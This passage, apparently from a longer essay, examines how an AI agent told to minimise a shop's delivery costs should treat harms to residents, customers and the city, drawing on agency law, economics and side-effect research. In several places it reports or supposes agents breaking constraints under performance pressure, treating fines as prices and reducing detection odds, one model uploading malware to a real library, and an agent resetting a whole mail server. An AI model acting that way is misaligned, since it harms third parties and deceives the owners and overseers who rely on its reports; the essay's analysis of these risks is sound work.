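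But predicting an agent's aim is different from predicting its actions. The owner knows that the agent will choose the cheapest plan it finds, but not whether that plan involves night vans or litter. Kolt observes that an agent running an online business might make an easily measured profit by ethically dubious means that are hard to measure. Similarly, under plan D the fine arrives only one time in ten. The rest of the time the accounts show €820 and nothing wrong, so an owner who checks only the bill will think the agent is doing very well.

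Defenders can answer that the owner can add rules, such as "no littering", that are as easy to check as a bill. This is a good answer, but it supports any plain rule, including "choose the cheapest lawful plan". That rule is nearly as plain as "choose the cheapest plan", although the agent has to judge what the law requires. Kolt thinks a rule against illegal conduct helps, but agents will probably need subtler rules too. The argument from predictability is strongest against the all-costs reading, which requires a price for every harm.

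### Spending the principal's money on strangers

An agent that chooses plan B over plan C spends €50 more of the shop's money, leaving the customers €300 better off and the residents €60 worse off. The owner might be delighted, and Friedman says that people who run their own business have every right to use their own money this way. But an instruction to cut costs doesn't give the agent that right. The American Law Institute requires agents to act only within their actual authority, and in one of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent that spends $150 on a delivery when the limit was $100 may have to pay the other $50 itself. An AI agent has no money of its own with which to repay the excess. OpenAI similarly prohibits its models from pursuing objectives other than those they are given.

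Friedman objected to business leaders acting as legislator, executive and judge at once without being elected. This objection may be stronger for AI developers than for executives. A generous executive affects one company, while a developer that trained its model to give other people's costs a quarter of the weight of the principal's would affect every business that used the model. It would be setting something like a tax rate for thousands of firms, many of which wouldn't know about it.

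However, an agent can also take things from third parties without authority. The city never agreed to let the shop's drivers leave packaging in the street, and the shop can't give its agent a permission that the shop itself lacks. DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal rather than a substitute who decides what would be best. This supports the defenders, because an extension of the shop shouldn't give away the shop's money. But the agent also has no more right to dump rubbish than the shop has, so keeping the street clean isn't a gift to the city, even if it costs the shop €10.

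Defenders can accept this and still object to plan B. They can say that customers have no right to a short delivery slot unless the shop has promised them one, and that only the shop can decide to do them that favour at its own expense. That seems correct, so the argument from authority depends on knowing who is entitled to what. It is a reason for an agent not to do third parties favours, but it doesn't justify violating their rights.

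### Plan D and the price of a fine

An agent that follows the principal-only reading literally chooses plan D. It treats the expected fine as an ordinary expense and breaks the law by leaving rubbish in the street to save €10.

A defender could accept this and point out that plan D does less damage overall than plan C. But they would have to give up the division of labour, which relies on the law to protect third parties. Here the expected fine is 8% of what the city spends on clearing up. If agents simply pay any fines, the law protects the city very little.

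Another defence is to count the shop's costs more fully. If the city catches the drivers, the shop may have to pay a lawyer, and it may lose customers who read about the case. Since the city catches them one time in ten, any further loss above €100 makes plan C cheaper. This stays within the principal-only reading and will often be realistic, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid detection. If the further loss is €300, plan D has an expected cost of €870 and the agent chooses plan C. If the agent then finds a way to halve the chance of detection, the expected cost of plan D falls to €845 and the agent switches back to plan D.

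The city could raise the fine instead. If the chance of detection stayed the same, any fine above €300 would make plan D more expensive than plan C, and a fine of €2,500 would match the damage. Raising the fine would be sensible for the city, but the agent has to act under the existing fines.

The remaining defence is that a legal duty isn't a cost. "Cost" still means the shop's cost, but the law rules out plan D before the agent compares costs. This fits both Friedman's essay and the Restatement, and most defenders would presumably choose it. But an agent that minimises its principal's costs only by lawful means is following at least the legal half of the bounded reading. Defenders can therefore keep their definition of "cost", but not the claim that the agent should consider nothing else. Without this concession, they can reject plan D only in cases where it would cause the shop other losses.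 Even with it, they can still prefer plan C to plan B, saving the shop €50 and keeping the customers waiting.

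## The case for cutting costs only within law and others' rights

On the bounded reading, the shop's agent rules out plan D as illegal, then picks the cheapest plan left, which is plan C. It doesn't count the residents' €60 or the customers' €300 when it compares prices. Most of the arguments for this approach come from the law on human agents.

### Limits and weights

In an earlier example, an agent could move up to ten units of a burden from its principal to other people. Moving *x* units left the principal with a cost of (10 − *x*)² and the others with a cost of *x*². Suppose the law allows the agent to move at most six units. Each unit moved lowers the principal's cost, so the agent moves all six, leaving the principal with a cost of 16 and the others with a cost of 36.

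An agent with no legal limit that gave other people's costs two-thirds the weight of its principal's would also move six units. If the burden became four times as costly to the principal, that agent would move about 8.6 units, because each unit moved would save the principal more, but the agent with the legal limit would still move six.

A fixed limit therefore protects other people's rights better than weighing their costs against the savings. An agent that weighs costs will leave rubbish in the street once the saving is large enough, but an agent that treats the litter law as a limit won't, however much it would save. The drawback is that the second agent ignores any harm within the limit. If the law allowed it to move nine units, it would move all nine, and the total cost would rise from 52 to 82.

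Limits can also leave an agent with no acceptable plan. If the owner set a budget of €845, only plan D would meet it, and the agent would have to tell the owner that it had found no lawful way to do the job within that budget. Under American agency law, a human agent who declines an unlawful instruction must likewise tell the principal, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*.

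### What a principal can authorise

Agency law gives an agent *implied authority* to do what it reasonably understands its principal to want, even if the instructions don't expressly say so. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't name a carrier, so the agent may choose one. Suppose the principal adds that the document must arrive by 10 a.m. and that the agent can spend up to $100. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, the agent probably has authority to pay the extra $20 for UPS.

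The agent in this example considers the purpose of the errand as well as its price. Similarly, an agent can't reasonably infer from "minimise delivery cost" that a furniture shop wants its packaging left in the street, since most owners would be embarrassed to find it there.

Some owners wouldn't mind plan D, so implied authority alone doesn't rule it out for them. But, as Riedl and Desai note, a principal can't authorise what the law forbids. According to the law review article *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a contract to perform an unlawful act is unenforceable, and a human agent who performs such an act on the principal's orders is personally liable.

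Company directors face a similar rule. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, American directors breach their duty of good faith if they intentionally cause their company to break the law. A director who approved plan D because the expected fine was only €20 would therefore wrong the company as well as the city, even if the company saved money.

These rules also protect the people an agent deals with. Riedl and Desai argue that if principals could keep the gains from their agents' actions and disown the harm, third parties couldn't trust agents and would stop dealing with them. They conclude that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where an action would break the law. This position is close to the bounded reading.

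Riedl and Desai think it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless objective will find and carry out a plan that overtly harms others. The evidence does not support this much optimism about existing training. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, most models broke constraints in at least a quarter of runs when working honestly risked missing a performance target.

### Why the law should set the limits

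O'Keefe and colleagues think the limits on how an agent saves money should come from the law rather than from the company that trained it. An agent that reliably does what its principal intends will break the law if the principal is willing to. They call such a system an "AI henchman", and it needs some restraint beyond its principal's intentions.

A developer could train its own ethical values into the model, but people disagree about those values. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the dispute over Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw white couples while drawing couples of other races. Many people concluded that AI products reflected the liberal politics of the companies' employees. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite research that places the models' stated views on the centre left, and note that critics further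 to the left have complained of bias too.

They concede that the law isn't perfectly legitimate either, but they think that in a republic it has a better claim to legitimacy than values that developers choose for themselves. Citizens can vote out the people who wrote a litter law but have no vote on how a company trains its model.

In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. The agent finds two identical ones and buys the more expensive one, because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's training favours that cause. The user never agreed to pay for the cause, and a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. An agent limited only by the law would buy the cheaper phonograph, since no law forbids buying it.

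This argument works well against developers who would spend users' money on contested causes, but it gives less support to the idea that an agent should consider only the law. It also relies on laws being made in a republic, and many agents will work under unelected governments, whose laws may permit a business to seize a family's land or require it to report its customers' opinions to the police.

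For this reason the bounded reading includes other people's rights as well as the law. Some rights, such as the right not to be defrauded or robbed, are so widely accepted that an agent can respect them without taking sides in politics. But adding more rights to the list brings back the disagreements that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

Their proposal is narrower than the bounded reading. They want agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They accept that even a law-following agent may occasionally break a law, because laws are open to interpretation and perfect enforcement would be undesirable. Extending their argument to a furniture shop and its packaging is reasonable, but a delivery agent would be hard to use if it treated two minutes of illegal parking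 as seriously as fraud.

Earlier legal scholars tended to assume that computers couldn't interpret laws written in ordinary language, so programmers would have to translate a small set of rules into code in advance. But language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect capable agents to find the relevant law, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

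### The contractor and the safety code

Anthropic's guidance for its AI model Claude includes something like the bounded reading. For cases where users' wishes conflict with other people's well-being, *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". A builder who refuses to leave out a fire door isn't siding with the neighbours against the client, and can still save the client money by using the cheapest bricks.

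The constitution generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is told to do. In one of its examples, a financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments without being asked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's orders.

This distinction matters for cost-cutting because the principal usually names the goal and leaves the means to the agent. If the owner orders all-day delivery slots, plan C is an instructed act, but if the owner asks only for low costs, the slots are the agent's idea and the stricter standard applies. The agent therefore has less excuse for harming others under a vague instruction than under a specific one. An owner who wants harsh but legal savings has to ask for them explicitly, which at least means that a person has made the decision.

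Anthropic also wants Claude to take care when helping people do things that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", which describes plan C fairly well. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. It should also treat unhelpfulness as a real downside. A loss of €3 per customer probably wouldn't justify refusing an explicit order to use plan C. But if customers learned about the all-day wait only after paying, their lack of consent would count against the plan.

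Parts of the constitution don't fit the bounded reading. In the sentence about the contractor, Anthropic also tells Claude to act in whatever way is "most beneficial" when interests conflict, which could favour plan B. Anthropic seems to want Claude to follow firm limits in the clearest cases and use judgement in the rest, including about costs that a purely bounded agent would ignore.

Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026 and expects to revise it in important ways. In September, Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) still described the January text as Claude's constitution. The article covers a panel where Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, said he couldn't claim that Claude would follow the document every time. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced the text, gave a similar warning.

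The Gazette also reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task, after wrongly concluding that it was working on a simulated internet. But another Claude model, Opus 4.7, had no violations in the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

### Outside costs that the law already counts

A lawful plan can still require the principal to spend money protecting strangers. Suppose one of the shop's vans carries wardrobes on its roof. Straps for the trip cost €40. Without them, there is a 2% chance that a wardrobe will fall off and do €3,000 of damage to a parked car.

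The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for such cases in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Here *B* is €40 and *P* × *L* is 0.02 × €3,000 = €60, so leaving out the straps is negligent.

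If the straps cost €70, the formula wouldn't require them. It also wouldn't require €40 straps that reduced the risk from 2% to 1%, since they would prevent an expected loss of only €30. Courts rarely have exact figures like these, but the formula describes the comparison they make when they ask whether someone took reasonable care.

The formula gives the car owner's losses the same weight as the shop's costs. Under the principal-only reading, an agent might also buy the straps, but only if it expected the shop to pay for the damage. If the car's owner could trace the van only half the time, the shop's expected liability would be €30, and that agent would save the shop €10 on average by leaving the straps off. A bounded agent would buy them however likely the owner was to trace the van, because driving without them would be negligent.

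Negligence law therefore gives third parties some of the protection that people might expect only from the all-costs reading. It also makes the bounded reading harder to apply than the phrase "cheapest lawful plan" suggests, because the agent may have to estimate other people's losses to know whether a plan is lawful. The need for such estimates is also what made the all-costs reading hard to check.

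Negligence law deals mainly with injury and damage to property, though, so a customer who loses a day waiting for a sofa will usually have no claim. If the law applied Hand's formula to waiting time, plan C would fail, because using plan A instead would cost the shop €150 and save customers €300. Plan B would pass, because avoiding the night noise would cost €100 and save the residents only €60.

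### When harm is lawful

Plan C, the lawful plan with the highest total cost, is still the most awkward result for the bounded reading. A better search makes the problem worse because it finds more harms that legislators haven't thought of.

Someone who defends plain legal limits could accept plan C and tell the city to change its laws. The philosopher Joseph Heath offers another answer in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He argues that society lets businesses pursue profit because competition usually turns that pursuit into lower prices and a better use of resources. To earn more, a firm has to make something people want or make it with less waste.

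This works only under certain conditions. Customers need to know what they are buying, firms need real competitors, and prices need to reflect the costs that production puts on other people. When these conditions fail, which economists call a market failure, a firm can profit without producing anything of value, for example by polluting a river or hiding a defect. Heath argues that the usual justification for seeking profit doesn't cover such gains. The law prevents many of them, but it is too slow and blunt to prevent them all. Firms should therefore refrain from profiting from market failures even when it is legal.

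Whether plan C is acceptable depends largely on what the customers knew. If the shop told them before they paid that the van might come at any hour, they could have bought from another shop, and some may have accepted the wait for a lower price. If they found out afterwards, the shop is profiting from their ignorance, and the agent should reject the plan.

Heath's approach is stricter about plan B, because the residents aren't customers and never had a choice. The shop would need to avoid the noise or pay them for it. If it paid them €60, plan B would cost the shop €960, still €40 less than plan A. The agent would need the owner's permission to offer that money and would otherwise have to use plan A.

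The approach allows the agent to make others worse off by haggling €50 off the van firm's price or taking business from a rival, because such losses are part of competition. The shop also doesn't have to pay for good causes. Friedman complained that executives who go beyond the law are spending the owners' money. Heath can reply that the owners had no good claim to money earned by exploiting a market failure.

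Heath's rule has two serious difficulties. If every other shop in town makes its customers wait all day, a shop that refuses may lose trade to its competitors, and the customers will wait anyway. The rule also requires judgement about which harms count as market failures, so the owner can no longer check the agent's work from the bill and the law alone. Even so, the rule explains why an agent should sometimes reject a lawful plan, and it does not require the agent to weigh every loss to everybody. I think it is the best way to repair the bounded reading.

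### When a fine looks like a price

The other main objection is that a bounded agent might not rule out plan D, as it is supposed to. The agent could take the litter law to mean "leave the packaging in the street and pay €200 if caught". The fine would then be a price, and paying it would be as lawful as paying for parking.

O'Keefe and colleagues trace this attitude to an 1897 essay by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes imagined a "bad man" who looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him. An AI henchman does much the same for its principal, obeying the law only when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention the legal scholar David Luban's "very bad man", who refuses to pay the fine and obstructs attempts to collect it. An agent that lowered the shop's expected fine by making the litter harder to trace would be closer to the very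 bad man.

Their alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People who take what Hart called the "internal point of view" accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for judging other people's. They needn't think the rule is morally right. A driver with this attitude stops at a red light on an empty road because the light is red, whatever the chance of a fine. An agent designed to behave the same way would not consider the size of the fine or the odds of detection when evaluating plan D.

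O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it is doubtful whether software can really accept a rule, but they reply that developers can design an agent to act as someone who accepts the rule would. This seems sufficient, since the city cares more about the packaging than about the agent's state of mind.

People may break a rule more often if they see the fine for it as a price. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at day-care centres in Haifa, some of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups increased at those centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine. The parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy. A model whose training counts fines merely as costs might likewise learn to treat breaking the law as something it can buy.

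An agent that takes the internal point of view still has to work out which payments are penalties. A congestion charge is a price for something the city permits, so the agent may pay it whenever the trip is worth the money, whereas a litter fine punishes something the city forbids. Parking tickets can be harder to classify, because some delivery companies budget for them and some cities have put up with this for years. When in doubt, the agent should ask the owner, who can ask the city.

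Even with the right attitude to fines, the agent would still reject plan D in favour of plan C, which costs €80 more in total across everyone affected. Defenders of the bounded reading have to accept this. They can reply that the figures are the agent's own estimates, and that a city can't function if every business obeys only the laws it calculates are worth obeying. That is a good reason to obey the litter law, but not a reason to prefer plan C to plan B.

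### Does agency law fit software?

Some legal scholars doubt that these rules can transfer from people to software. Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, so it is unclear who counts as the principal when a model's trainer, provider and user all shape what it does. The agent may also be unable to tell who is instructing it, and if it mistakes a stranger for its principal, it will misjudge what its principal wants. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which an outsider gained administrator access by copying the owner's display name.

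They raise a similar problem about reasonable care. Courts can judge a surgeon or an estate agent against the standards of a profession, which licensing exams, past cases and insurers have helped to define. AI agents have no such standards. One agent they describe reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, a mistake few human assistants would make.

The most damaging doubt is whether the threat of punishment can restrain an AI agent. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, gives the example of a seller who tells an estate agent to describe a cracked house as well maintained. A human agent refuses for fear of losing their licence or being sued by the buyers. An AI agent without safeguards writes the false description because it has no licence, money or freedom to lose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that a model may contain a great deal of legal knowledge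 without ever facing legal consequences. It adds that an agent can create further agents, which makes it even harder for the responsible person to keep control.

These are good reasons not to rely on the threat of punishment to restrain software, and they strengthen the case for building legal limits into it. Cheong and colleagues point out that human agents have their own reasons to be cautious, whereas designers have to build caution into an AI agent. In their example of the cracked house, the AI agent with safeguards refuses because it has a rule against assisting fraud.

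The view that agents should cut costs only within the law and others' rights doesn't depend on software being a legal agent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that, whatever their legal status, AI agents that act in the world will in practice either comply with the law or violate it. If the shop's agent has the packaging left in the street, the street is littered whether or not a court would call the software a legal agent.

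It is harder to settle who the principal is. Suppose the company that sells the delivery agent has told it to favour a van firm that pays commission. When the agent follows the instruction "Minimise delivery cost", it might then be serving the shop, the agent's seller or both, and agency law doesn't clearly settle which. But neither has the right to litter the street, so plan D is ruled out whoever the principal is.

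## The case for counting everyone's costs

On the all-costs reading, an agent told to minimise costs should minimise the sum of its principal's costs and everyone else's. The shop's agent therefore chooses plan B. Plan C is lawful and €50 cheaper for the shop, but its total cost is €190 higher.

In general, the agent minimises

*C*₀ + *w*₁*C*₁ + *w*₂*C*₂ + …

where *C*₀ is the principal's cost, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the costs to each other person, and each *w* is the weight the agent gives that person's costs. The pure all-costs reading sets every weight to 1. Setting them all to 0 gives the principal-only reading. The table scores the four delivery plans with the same weight for everyone outside the shop.

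| Plan | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| B | €900 | €930 | €960 |
| C | €850 | €1,000 | €1,150 |
| D | €840 | €955 | €1,070 |

The agent picks plan D if it gives third parties' costs a weight of 0, and plan B if the weight is 0.5 or 1. People can therefore agree on plan B even if they disagree about whether a euro of cost to a stranger should count fully or half.

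Welfare economics, fairness and the owner's values each give the agent a reason to put some weight on other people's costs. Only the owner's values help determine what the instruction means. If the arguments from welfare economics and fairness succeed, they give the agent a duty that overrides the instruction.

### A cost is a cost whoever bears it

Welfare economics, which includes Pigou's comparison of private and social product, judges outcomes by how well off they leave everyone. A customer's wasted day is as real a loss as a tank of diesel. Suppose the shop switched from plan C to plan B and charged each of its 100 customers €1.10 more. The €110 would cover the shop's €50 and pay the residents €60 for the noise, and each customer would still be €1.90 better off than under plan C. An agent that chooses plan C therefore passes up an arrangement that everyone could have preferred.

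The obvious objection is that nobody is likely to compensate the residents. The total cost is lower, but they lose sleep while the customers gain a free day. Defenders can reply that the same people gain from the rule on other occasions, since a person with one agent is a third party to thousands of others. In the earlier example of two roads to a station, agents that gave all drivers' time equal weight would cut the average trip from an hour to 45 minutes, and drivers who took turns on the short road would all save time overall.

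This reply works well for harms that fall on different people each time, but badly for harms that keep falling on the same people, such as nightly van noise for families living beside a warehouse.

Even where the argument succeeds, it is about how agents ought to behave and isn't evidence of what the shop's owner meant. The exception is when the principal acts for the people who bear the costs. A city council might tell an agent to cut the cost of rubbish collection, and the agent might save money by making residents carry their bins half a mile. The council serves those residents, so "cost" in its instruction plausibly includes their effort.

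### Justifying a plan to the people it affects

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two common views about which values an AI system should follow. One is that it should follow human intentions, and the other is that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance to systems that deal with many parties in many settings, and that both neglect the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people it affects, who may hold quite different beliefs about what matters. They would instead align AI with principles that emerge from fair processes.

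On this view, a customer who took a day off work is owed a justification for plan C, and the owner's wish to save money justifies the plan to the owner but not to the customer.

But fairness alone doesn't imply the weighted sum. Suppose the €60 of noise in plan B falls on three households at €20 each, while the €300 of waiting in plan C falls on 100 customers at €3 each. Adding up the losses favours plan B. A resident could object that she loses nearly seven times as much under plan B as any customer does under plan C. Under a principle that protected whoever stood to lose most, plan C would be better than plan B, and plan A better than both. A fair process might also result in fixed rights, which would return the agent to the bounded reading.

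*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* emphasizes accountability more than the choice of principle. It compares AI systems with public health officials and car designers, whose contested decisions people usually have good reason to accept because elected bodies oversee them indirectly and they can give reasons that others can challenge. Adding up everyone's costs helps with accountability because a resident who learns that the agent priced her night of broken sleep at €20 can at least dispute the figure.

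The neighbours' claim doesn't depend on what the owner meant. It would be just as strong if the owner had explicitly written "ignore the neighbours". Fairness therefore supports a duty to third parties, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should meet that duty by adding up costs.

### An owner who cares about the neighbours

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Hart and Zingales accept Friedman's premise that many companies should serve their shareholders, but deny that shareholders want only money. Some shareholders pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage would presumably want a company they own to do the same.

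In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage *d* to other people, measured in money. A shareholder gives that damage a weight λ between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean action if

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / *d*.

For example, suppose the clean action earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 but causes $60 of pollution. The shareholder votes for the clean action if λ, the weight in the weighted sum, exceeds 50/60, or 5/6. The shop's owner could prefer plan B to plan C with a much lower λ, because plan B costs the shop €50 more but saves other people a net €240.

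Friedman would tell the company to earn the larger profit and let shareholders do good with it. Hart and Zingales agree in the case of charity, since shareholders can donate as easily as the company can. They disagree with him when individuals can't undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who spent the profit on gun control might achieve less than the company would by not selling the magazines. Similarly, the owner who saves €50 with plan C can't use it to give 100 customers their days back.

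Surprisingly, competition in the model can lower the weight an owner must place on harm to others before giving up a dirty method. Suppose a firm can make 100 units at €8 each by a dirty method that does €250 of damage, or at €10 each by a clean one. At a price of €12, going clean lowers its profit from €400 to €200, so the owner must give the damage a weight above 0.8 to choose it. If competition pushes the price down to €9, the dirty method earns only €100 and the clean one loses money, so the alternative is to close. Closing gives up €100 of profit, so a weight above 0.4 is enough. Hart and Zingales caution that workers and managers may care a great deal about the firm's survival, and that a dirtier rival may take over the trade.

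An instruction expresses what the principal wants, so this argument supports reading it as giving costs to others whatever weight the owner gives them, which may be 0.1 or 0. In the pollution example, a shareholder with a weight of 0.8 votes for the dirty action, although the clean one leaves everyone $10 better off in total.

The agent also has to find out how much weight the owner gives to other people's costs. Hart and Zingales favour letting shareholders vote on company policy, and doubt that founders can write mission statements clear enough for courts to enforce. Their model assumes that people count damage to others only when they feel responsible for the decision. An owner who would have rejected plan C if asked may therefore accept the savings when the agent never describes the plan. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they argue that shareholder welfare explains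 why investors have been pressing companies to take environmental and social steps that may lower their market value.

### Building the weight into an agent

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built such weights into agents that learn by reinforcement, which means that they try actions, receive numerical rewards and come to favour whatever earns most. An ordinary agent of this kind collects only its own reward, *r*. The considerate agent collects α₁*r* at each step and, when it finishes its task, the extra amount

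γ × α₂ × Σ P(*V*) *V*(*s*′).

Here *s*′ is the state the agent leaves the world in. *V*(*s*′) is someone else's expected future return, the total reward that person can expect to collect from then on. The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, so it averages over possible *V*s, weighting each by its probability P(*V*). The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If α₁ is 1, α₂ has the same role as *w*.

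Because the agent is penalized for other people's losses only when it finishes, it may have a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy does finish if finishing is possible, the agent loses some reward at every step, and later rewards are not discounted. Under those conditions, an agent that never finished would lose an unlimited amount of reward.

The experiments used small grid worlds. In one, two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box there and leave. The second agent followed a fixed routine, while the first learned how to behave under different weights.

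| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave almost no weight to the second, it kept the key. Returning it would have lost the first agent one point and saved the second 90, so any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011, was enough to make the first agent return it. Above a weight of 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which moved eight points from the first to the second without improving the total.

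A higher weight can even lower the total. In another world, the shortest path to the exit went through a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever somebody crossed it. An agent with a weight of 0 on the owner trampled the flowers, and one with a weight of 1 walked round them. With a weight of 10, the agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forced a third agent to take the longer path, so the two agents together lost more than the 20 points the fence saved the owner.

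Most of the benefit to others in these worlds came from consideration that took little extra effort, though the researchers chose the numbers and real harms may be harder to avoid. They also tried other ways of combining people's interests. In a world where several agents wanted to play with one doll, an agent that maximised the average return left the doll near most of the others. An agent that looked after the worst-off left it where the longest walk to reach it was as short as possible. An agent that counted only losses did not move it, since doing so would have harmed someone.

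The same group restated the method for today's more autonomous agents in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024). They imagine a robot cook in a student kitchen that cleans up, leaves some milk and keeps allergens out of other people's food. They suggest that designers could give more weight to whoever has the lowest expected return, which would answer part of the resident's complaint about plan B.

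### Penalties for closing off the agent's own options

Other researchers tried to prevent side effects without any information about other people. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave an agent extra reward for remaining able to carry out tasks that someone might set it later. A reachable goal *N* steps away earns the agent γ^*N*, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a goal two steps away earns 0.81, one ten steps away earns about 0.35, and an unreachable one earns nothing. An agent that breaks a vase therefore loses the reward for every future task that involves the vase.

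Counting everyone's costs is better than simply penalising irreversible acts, because a penalty for irreversibility is the same whether a cook breaks an egg to make an omelette or sets fire to the kitchen.

Rewarding an agent for preserving its options, however, gives it a reason to take food away from someone about to eat it, because the agent cannot do anything with the food once it is eaten. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing the agent's options with those it would have had under a default policy, such as doing nothing. The comparison has to assume that the agent followed the default from the start of the task. Suppose the agent opens a door on its way to the shop, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the default restarts after each step, the default outcome includes a broken vase as soon as the door is open, so the agent gains nothing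 by closing the door.

These methods suit accidents such as broken vases. They are much less suited to cost-shifting, because the delivery agent keeps all its own options when a resident loses a night's sleep or a customer wastes a day. They can also discourage changes that nobody minds. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote Amodei and colleagues' earlier observation that side effects matter as a stand-in for harm to others, and that an agent need not avoid a side effect everyone likes.

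### Developments in 2025 and 2026

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) continues the work on options. It builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals, but replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts while the agent runs. The method has formal guarantees about how often violations occur.

Other researchers have continued to count bystanders directly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studied assistants that maximise a user's "empowerment", roughly the user's ability to control what happens. In 106 simulated layouts, this left a bystander with less control. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained control in 52% of the layouts, with no significant change in the rest. Across all 106, bystanders collected more reward and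 users less.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the unwanted side effects of language model agents when evaluating them rather than when training them. One exception is *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which fine-tuned models on choices calculated from explicit formulas. One formula counted only the player's own payoff, while the other added a moral term, the payoff the player would get if the opponent copied its move. This term rewards behaviour that would go well if everyone adopted it, which is different from putting a weight on the opponent's losses.

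A penalty can also change how language-model agents treat people who aren't present. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) penalised agents for favours that harmed an absent team. The share of favours that were harmful fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks in which agents did any favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

### Whose costs get a weight

The formula needs a list of people, and leaving someone off gives them a weight of 0. If the shop's agent gave full weight to the residents and the city but left out the customers, it would score plan C at €850 and choose it. No list of everyone a delivery affects could be complete, since it would range from the rival shop to people not yet born.

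Defenders can answer that the agent needs to find only the losses that could change its choice. Plan B beats plan A by €40 in total, so someone left out of the count matters only if plan B costs them over €40 more than plan A does. The rival shop's lost sale is mostly a transfer, so it barely changes the total. The search is therefore manageable for sofas, but much less so for an agent that buys chemicals or power stations, where small harms to millions of people can add up.

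An agent may also weight people's costs unevenly in ways nobody chose. Cassel (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how much consideration AI models show one another and found that Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured members of their own model family. This doesn't show that they favour some people over others, but it is a reason to set the weights openly and test for them instead of relying on whatever training produces.

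### Pricing noise and lost time

Residents and customers don't bill the shop for the costs it shifts onto them, but economists often infer prices for such costs from people's choices. For example, houses on quiet streets sell for more than similar houses on noisy ones, and travellers pay extra for faster trains.

But these prices also depend on how much money people have. Suppose the vans can use either of two streets, each with ten households. Each household on the richer street would pay €9 for a quiet night, and each on the poorer street €4. An agent that relied on these figures would send the vans down the poorer street every night. It could instead use one price for everyone's lost sleep, say €6, which seems fairer. But that price no longer reflects what the households would pay, so somebody has to justify it in another way.

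Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. Different agents may collect rewards on very different scales, and it is hard to know which weights would make those rewards comparable. They also don't offer a way to obtain realistic estimates of other people's expected returns. They mention an earlier method, empathetic Q-learning, which estimates another's gain by working out what the agent would receive if the two swapped places. This method assumes that both want some of the same things, so a software agent, which doesn't sleep, would learn little from it about how night noise affects people.

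But the agent often doesn't need an exact price. With the other figures unchanged, plan B has the lowest total unless the noise costs the residents more than €100. Plan C would have a lower total than plan B only if a day's waiting cost the average customer less than €1.10. The agent can report these limits and let the owner judge whether the true figures might lie beyond them. When the plans' totals are closer, the choice will depend on the exact prices, and the objection applies again.

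### Errors in the estimates

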